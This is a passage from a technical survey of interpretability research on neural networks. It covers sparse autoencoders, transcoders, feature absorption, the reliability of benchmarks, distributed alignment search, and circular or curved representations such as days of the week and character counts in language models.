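where r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Suppose that β = 2 and that a feature needs a score of at least 3 to produce a match. Every feature up to rank r₀/2 then qualifies. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles r₀, for example from 100 to 200, so the number of matches also doubles, from 50 to 100, while their share halves. The clean neurons get cleaner as well, with the score at rank 50 rising from 3 to 15. In the model, a score of 3 in both networks means that the two neurons have a correlation of 0.75, and a score of 15 means 0.94.

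This accounts for both trends with a single mechanism, but it is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because the model assumes more features than neurons. The researchers also had no independent measurement of β, so any exponent below 1 would have fitted.

An unmatched neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic, since it could respond to one clear feature that the other network divides up differently. A matched neuron could in principle respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues had considered finding polysemantic neurons by comparing models, but warned that this works only if networks group features at random. In their toy models, correlations in the data strongly influenced which features were grouped together, so two networks trained on similar data might well form the same mixture. The rising selectivity of matched neurons suggests that this usually doesn't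 happen.

DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, is an exception to the trend. Its matched neurons did not increase steadily with model size, although those of its predecessor, DINOv2, did. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are distributed over neurons.

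## Sparse dictionaries that turn population codes into units, from 2023

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons will respond to more than one feature. Elhage's team had suggested either training networks that don't mix features or learning a larger set of units from an existing network's activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe trying the first approach and giving up on it. Some of their models could activate only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

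They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. Since language models learn by predicting the next token, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not make all the neurons readable. They left the model unchanged and learned new units from its activations.

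### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small separate network with one hidden layer. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding, some of which set out to explain cells in the visual cortex. For each activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b

and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

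The encoder turns x into a list f, usually much longer than x. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d, which are directions of length 1. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes activity in f. Researchers call the entries of f "features" or "latents". "Latent" is clearer, because an entry may not match a feature that the model represents.

Suppose two neurons represent three features: French text along (1, 0), computer code along (−0.5, 0.87) and dates along (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE has learned these directions and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with zero biases. For activations of (−1, 1.73), the encoder's dot products are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original vector apart from rounding. Only the latent for code fires, although both neurons are active and the first contributes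 to all three features.

The three directions add up to zero, so latents of 1, 3 and 1 rebuild x just as well as 0, 2 and 0. The penalty selects the sparse answer because its latents sum to 2 instead of 5.

The penalty also distorts that answer. For a single feature of strength 2, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent is 1.8, and the latent for any feature weaker than 0.2 is set to zero. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE leaves a latent unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold.

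The method works best when few features are active at once. If French and code are both present at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73), the encoder gives each feature a strength of 1, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. More elaborate search methods can solve such cases. Bricken and colleagues tried several, but worried that the methods might recover features that the language model cannot use. An SAE's encoder is similar in power to an MLP layer, so the model can probably pick out whatever the encoder can.

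### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused mostly on one with 4,096. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many latents were far more specific, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

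An annotator scored neurons and latents for interpretability on a scale up to 14 without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. When the model ran on reconstructed activations, it kept 79% of the improvement that the MLP layer makes to its predictions.

This was the first strong evidence that learned units could be much easier to read than neurons in a language model. But neurons may be unusually mixed in a model that has only 512 of them to handle general text, so we can't infer from the median of 0 how readable neurons are in larger models. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

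Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse dictionaries to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream in the middle of the model. One latent fired for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. For 82% of latents, no MLP neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, so examining neurons one at a time would probably not have revealed these latents.

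Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. About two-thirds of its 34 million latents never fired.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how readable latents are without writing descriptions of them. They trained SAEs on SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model. In each trial, an evaluator saw five short passages. Four activated the same latent to a similar degree, and the evaluator had to find the fifth, which didn't activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 latents, human accuracy averaged 65%, and was 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

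The researchers did the evaluation themselves and didn't test neurons for comparison. But the passages came from the whole range of activation strengths, which most studies of image units ignored. Many latents have a recognisable meaning even when only weakly active, but a dictionary also contains plenty of units that people can't interpret.

### Circuits of learned units

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model. It doesn't show how latents in one layer produce latents in the next, because the path between them runs through thousands of neurons. A transcoder removes those neurons from the path by learning to do the MLP layer's job:

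transcoder(h) = W_d ReLU(W_e h + b_e) + b_d

loss = ‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The formula is almost the same as for an SAE, but the target is the layer's output instead of its input. Each latent has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The dot product of one latent's output direction and a later latent's input direction gives a fixed weight between them.

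In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. If f(k) is the list of latents at layer k, the approximation for layer l is

output(l) ≈ W_d(1→l) f(1) + W_d(2→l) f(2) + … + W_d(l→l) f(l)

A feature that persists through ten layers then needs only one latent instead of ten, which makes circuits shorter.

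Substituting these latents for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. To explain the original model's answer to a prompt, Ameisen's team runs the original on that prompt and copies its attention patterns and normalisation factors into the replacement. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The two models then agree exactly on this prompt, and every latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms.

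Suppose a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" latent, so it contributes 1.2 to the "Texas" latent's input. If a "state" latent contributes 0.5 and the error terms contribute 0.3, the total input is 2.0, of which 15% is unexplained. An attribution graph shows every such contribution as an arrow. The researchers then remove the parts that hardly affect the answer and manually group latents with similar meanings.

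Jack Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and then to latents that promote the answer "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and added latents for California from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

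This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because the researchers predicted the effect of a specific change. It is weaker evidence that the model computes the step in the way the graph shows, since a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation. Without error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen's team said they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some transcoder latents were also near-copies of single neurons rather than new units.

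### What the reconstruction misses

In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so even this very large dictionary had left out information the model needed.

The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct also matters more than its size suggests. Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations, and found that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions substantially more.

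In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that much of the reconstruction error in SAEs is systematic, not just noise. A linear function of the original activations predicted about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones, which makes it less likely that size alone will solve the problem. The error terms in an attribution graph at least show how much is left unexplained, but nobody can interpret an arrow from an error term.

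### Splitting and absorption

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, the 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three: one mainly for digits, one mainly for letters, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Both descriptions can be accurate, so we can't determine how many features a model has by counting latents. A dictionary can similarly split a continuous curve into latents that each cover one stretch.

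Absorption is worse, because it makes a latent's obvious label wrong. David Chanin and colleagues studied it in *A Is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. Some latents seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on a few of them, such as "short". A latent for the word "short" encoded its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "begins with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word short" has the direction (0, 1). The activations for "snake" are (1, 0), and those for "short" are (1, 1), since "short" has both features. A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents for "short", for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent uses the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The S latent still fires for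 "snake" but not for "short" if its encoder computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the one with the misleading latent has the lower training loss.

Chanin's team found absorption in every SAE they tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not get rid of it. Bart Bussmann and colleagues responded in 2025 with Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so it can't leave parts of a general feature to specialised latents outside it. This reduced absorption, but it is hard to eliminate because an SAE can lower any sparsity penalty by merging a specific feature with a general one that always accompanies it.

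### Different seeds, different units

SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose's companion study, dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents across seeds. The researchers concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

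Xiangchen Song and colleagues replied that researchers can measure and improve consistency. With suitable settings, they reached an average similarity of about 0.8 between matched latents from different runs. That is encouraging, but many latents could still lack a close match. Splitting may also explain part of the disagreement, because two dictionaries can divide the same general feature in different ways. A researcher who finds a latent in one dictionary therefore can't assume that another equally good dictionary would contain it.

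### Simple baselines

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents make it easier to detect known concepts. They trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either a few latents or the model's activations. They included conditions in which cleaner units should help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. Logistic regression on the activations did better overall than the classifiers that used latents.

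Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. Their AxBench tests rate each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. SAE latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than a direction computed by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority after a disappointing test on a safety-related detection task.

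Kenny Peng and colleagues defended SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. This is a fair point, because the competing methods need labelled examples and SAEs don't. But if latents were the model's own basic units, one would expect them to work about as well as a direction computed from two averages.

Some of the weakness in steering comes from choosing the wrong latents. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. The rank correlation between a dictionary's readability and its steering score was 0.30, so the more readable of two dictionaries was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores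 by an average of 52.52% over the best existing selection method. But the correlation with readability fell to about zero, so the latents that are easiest to describe are not reliably the ones that best control the model.

### Can anyone tell which dictionary is better?

Research on better SAEs relies on benchmarks because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of these benchmarks. He repeated tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions.

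Two of the benchmarks failed badly. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are male, then silence the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether silencing the latents for one category, such as a profession, leaves classifiers for related categories intact. Scores on its standard version had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the latents matched the true directions. With 500 latents silenced, scores on both benchmarks fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

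The most reliable benchmark was a version of Kantamneni's classification test with 113 datasets. A simpler version that Chanin ran on the artificial data tracked the true quality of SAEs fairly well, but it was so easy that it couldn't separate the good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Among SAEs for a real language model that differed in only one setting, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

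Chanin also cites work by Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including automatic descriptions. A high score may therefore reflect the test more than the quality of the dictionary. Unfavourable results are open to the same doubt, but the comparisons with logistic regression and prompting are less affected because they measure performance on a task and don't assume that anyone knows the true features.

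### Concepts spread over many latents

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, tried to define what would make a set of units fundamental. They require two things. The units must reconstruct the activations accurately, which they call fidelity, and different combinations of units must not produce the same activations. If at most K units are active at once, each combination is unique whenever

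largest overlap between two units < 1 / (2K − 1)

With 3 active units, the overlap between any two dictionary elements must be below 0.2, and with 50 active units it must be below about 0.01. Real dictionaries always contain some pairs that overlap more, so Hu and colleagues define stability as the highest quantile of the data at which the condition still holds.

By this measure, MLP neurons have high fidelity but low stability. But the comparison is somewhat biased against neurons in gated models, because their activations are rarely exactly zero. Counting every nonzero activation makes K very large, even if only a few neurons contribute much.

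Hu and colleagues then designed an SAE whose latents can be positive or negative and drop to zero only between two learned thresholds. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, it had the highest fidelity and stability of the five designs they trained. Its stability was always above 98%, and its fidelity was above 95% in all but one case. When they averaged the results for each of the 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, those with higher stability tended to have latents with more consistent meanings (rank correlation 0.71).

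To test whether these latents match human concepts, the researchers used HowNet, a database in which experts have labelled words and phrases with basic components of meaning, such as "morning" or "bacteria". For each of 2,135 concepts, they searched every layer for the latent that fired for the set of terms best matching those with that label. They then added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the match, and counted a term as included if any latent in the combination fired for it. Recall is the share of a concept's terms that the latents fired for. Precision is the share of the terms they fired for that belong to the concept, and F1 combines the two measures.

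| Model | Recall, best latent | F1, best latent | Recall, combination | F1, combination | Average latents in combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 58 |

Precision was around 0.6 to 0.7 for both single latents and combinations. The best latent for a concept was reasonably specific but missed about three-quarters of the concept's terms. Only about 1% of concepts had a single latent that matched almost perfectly. The concept "day" took 166 latents, while two latents in Gemma 2 2B covered all eight HowNet terms for "Malawi", plus the name of the country's currency, which is missing from HowNet.

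The search probably produced part of the improvement. Each dictionary had more than 140,000 latents but was trained on only about 123,000 terms, so it had enough latents for one per term. The search accepted any latent for which at least half of the active terms belonged to the concept, so a latent that fires for just two terms qualifies if one of them belongs. With enough such latents, a search could cover an arbitrary list of terms with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Hu and colleagues showed that the F1 did not depend on how many layers a combination spanned, but this doesn't address the problem, because they chose and scored the combinations on the same terms. They would need to score the combinations on new terms to address it.

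Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found the same advantage for combinations of latents in image models, with better controls. A concept such as "striped belly" might be split between a latent for stripes and one for bellies, so neither matches it alone. Because larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a match by chance, Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with that attribute. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the image pairs, and dictionaries of moderate size gave the best balance.

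These results are evidence against one unit per concept, at least for the concepts people use. Many of the learned units have clearer descriptions than individual neurons do, but most human concepts still correspond to a population of these units. The rule for combining them can be as simple as "any of these latents is active", which is easier to understand than a weighted sum over thousands of mixed neurons. But a list of 50 or 60 latents is still a long description of one concept, and another dictionary might need a different list.

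## Circles, curves and subspaces that span many units, from 2023

A list of latents from a sparse dictionary doesn't show how the concepts they represent are related. To find this out, researchers have to compare the activations for many inputs and see what shape they form. The first complete example came from a network small enough to analyze by hand.

### Circles in a network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to 0 after 112. A clock face works the same way with 12 hours. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 240 + 180 = 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

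The trained network also adds by turning, but on five circles at once. On each circle, the number n is at the angle wn, where w = 360° × k / 113 and the frequency k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network's input weights supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and its attention and MLP layers combine them by the rules

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

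The logit of a possible answer c is then close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five circles, which is largest when c is right. With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is about 3 degrees from the right one, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113, so its cosine is 0.998 instead of 1. But if all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this one about 1.4.

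Most neurons belong to a single circle. A simple formula with one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues grouped these neurons by frequency, they found that each group affects the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its own frequency. These neurons therefore have short descriptions, and together they produce the circles, much like the four angle neurons described earlier. Replacing the activations of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines halved the loss, while removing those ten raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

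This neat grouping appears only if the researcher analyses the right variable. In a network trained to multiply modulo 113, the same frequency analysis gives a dense mixture, which seemed to suggest a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mixture to the choice of analysis. If every number is written as a power of the same base, multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. When the analysis uses these exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the neurons again form clean groups. Even for addition, different training settings can lead to different mechanisms, according to earlier work cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

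### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They first defined when a feature really has more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds, of which only one applies at a time. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other (a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0) and both are active at most points on the circle.

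Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, because it can then rebuild each point with few of them. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. These three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. In Mistral 7B they found days and months. An autoencoder that has split a circle among many latents can therefore still help to recover it, but only if someone groups the right latents. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether more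 exist.

The researchers then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly, although it has the circles too. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, so two dimensions are enough to specify the starting day for these models. The experiment doesn't show that the models reach the answer by moving around the circle.

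Engels and colleagues also suspected that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" landed slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same shifts. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it equally far along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

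The space between the days seems to be mostly empty. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activations moved along one day's radius towards the centre, rather than around the circle. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained. When they moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

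Discrete states are especially likely for the seven named days of the week, so these results may not carry over to a variable such as colour. They do show that drawing a smooth curve through a few averages doesn't make the points between them meaningful.

### Distributed alignment search

Engels and colleagues knew which shape they were looking for. Researchers can use a more general method, distributed alignment search (DAS), to look for any variable they think a network computes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because earlier tests relied on the assumption that each variable has its own set of neurons.

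The researcher first writes down a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables, such as "starting month" and "number of months to add". DAS then looks for a subspace of the network's activations that carries one of these variables. It runs the network on an original prompt and on a second prompt, giving activations h_o and h_c, and computes

h = h_o + R (Rᵀ h_c − Rᵀ h_o)

R is a matrix whose k columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h within the subspace that the columns span. The formula replaces those k coordinates with the ones from the second prompt and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The network then continues from the edited h. Training adjusts R, but not the network, so that the network's output matches the causal model's output after the same swap. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps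 for which the two outputs match. For example, suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If the subspace carries the starting month, swapping it should change the answer from June to December.

In Geiger and colleagues' smallest example, a network has to output "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It has two linear units that rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

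h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is true if the two units' activations, h₁ and h₂, add up to more than 1.8. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) when only q is 1, and (0.60, 1.28) when both p and q are 1. If the first unit carried p, copying its activation from the second case into the first should make the output true. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. Along the direction R = (0.94, 0.34), the value Rᵀh equals p. Copying that value from the second case into the first adds 0.94 to the first unit and 0.34 to the second, which raises the sum to 1.88 and makes the output true. Someone who swapped only one unit at a time would have wrongly concluded that the network has no separate representation of p.

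DAS finds a subspace but doesn't identify meaningful axes within it. Rotating the columns of R within the subspace leaves RRᵀ unchanged, so each swap gives the same result as before. The researcher also has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made this choice part of the training and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model.

A high score shows that swapping the subspace has the predicted effect on the tested prompts, but not that the causal model is the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether mechanistic explanations are unique, classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method because the researcher proposes an algorithm first and then searches for it. Geiger and colleagues describe a case where a perfect score left room for another explanation. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the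 two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words with a perfect score, but the subspace contained separate representations of the two words, and copying both words also copies the relation between them. In a different network, which compared pairs of objects, they found representations of "same" and "different" that did not split into separate representations of the two objects.

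Another problem is that h combines parts of two real activation vectors, and the combination may never occur in normal use. The network's response to it may therefore be weak evidence of how the network usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this risk.

### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed study of a curve in a large model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. The model must track how many characters the current line already has, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. The researchers used prose that they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

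Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents in a sparse dictionary that respond to the number of characters so far. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. They compare these latents to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstruct this curve well, apart from small kinks, because two or three are usually active at once and their relative strengths specify a point between them.

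A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without the problems of a straight line or a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would be simpler, but it would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable from their neighbours. Separate dimensions would use up space that the model needs for other things.

A curve also lets the model compare two numbers with a rotation. How strongly an attention head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. Suppose counts and line widths both lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. Their dot product is then largest when the count equals the width, which is too late to be useful. If the head first rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the dot product is largest when 5 characters remain, whether the line is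 50 or 80 characters wide. On a straight line, the dot product would be count × width, which keeps growing with the count and so has no peak.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the real curve, "twisting" it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

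Several experiments tested whether the model uses the curve, and together they are much stronger evidence that it does than the curve's shape is. Removing the curve's subspace in an early layer greatly worsened predictions of line breaks but hardly affected predictions of other tokens. In a line of 42 characters, changing only the six coordinates of the count changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break, although most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

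Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Either can specify the count, but the latents break a single rotation into many interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But the researchers needed the latents to find the curve. Their first attempts, without latents, failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For steps that involve the meaning of words, they had no curve and relied on latents alone.

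The two levels of description match convincingly, but neither consists of neurons. The discrete units are latents of a learned dictionary, and attention heads build most of the curve. The five main heads in the first layer each add a nearly straight line, and these lines sum to a curve. Reassuringly, dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve in similar ways, although the larger ones split some latents by line width.

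### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, with all text wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, the share of variance in the count that a linear probe explained at the best layer, and the share of variance in the average activations that three dimensions captured.

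| Model | Correct line breaks | Probe (R²) | Three dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The modern models have smooth, ordered curves, while GPT-2 has a less coherent one and rarely predicts the line breaks. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 has more parameters than either Pythia model. T-Tech suspects the training data. But the smaller Pythia model represents the count about as clearly as the larger one and predicts far fewer breaks correctly, so a clear curve isn't enough to do the task. The probes are also only correlational. They don't show whether a model represents the number of characters so far or the number remaining, because every line had the same width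 and the two always added up to about 150.

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four other tasks: tracking the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They studied two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Curves covered by place-cell-like latents appeared when a model could work out the variable from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Claude is an exception, because it has to combine many tokens to count characters and still has a clean curve. The amount of twisting also varied, and for indentation it was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen than in the Gemma models. Swapping activations showed that the subspaces carried relevant information in every case, even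 those without a neat curve.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected circles to individual neurons in a full-sized language model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. The obvious method would be to start at August on the circle of months and rotate by six months, like the small network that adds modulo 113.

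They used DAS to find where the model combines the two inputs. Just before layer 18's MLP, at the last token of the prompt, they could swap the starting month with 93% accuracy and the number of months with 98%. Just after this MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and they could swap the answer instead, with 85% accuracy. The results for weekdays and hours were similar. In ordinary addition, the answer also appeared after this MLP, although DAS separated the two inputs less cleanly. This MLP therefore does much of the calculation in all four tasks.

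Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the token for the starting month, as Engels and colleagues had, but at the last token they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The MLP produces an ordinary sum. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Copying the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to make the model answer 14.

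The second experiment distinguishes between the two explanations particularly well. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but after copying, the model gave different numbers for them. It answered with the copied sum, or sometimes that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The model was also always right when the sum was 12 or less but only 55% of the time when the sum passed December, although passing December should make no difference on a circle.

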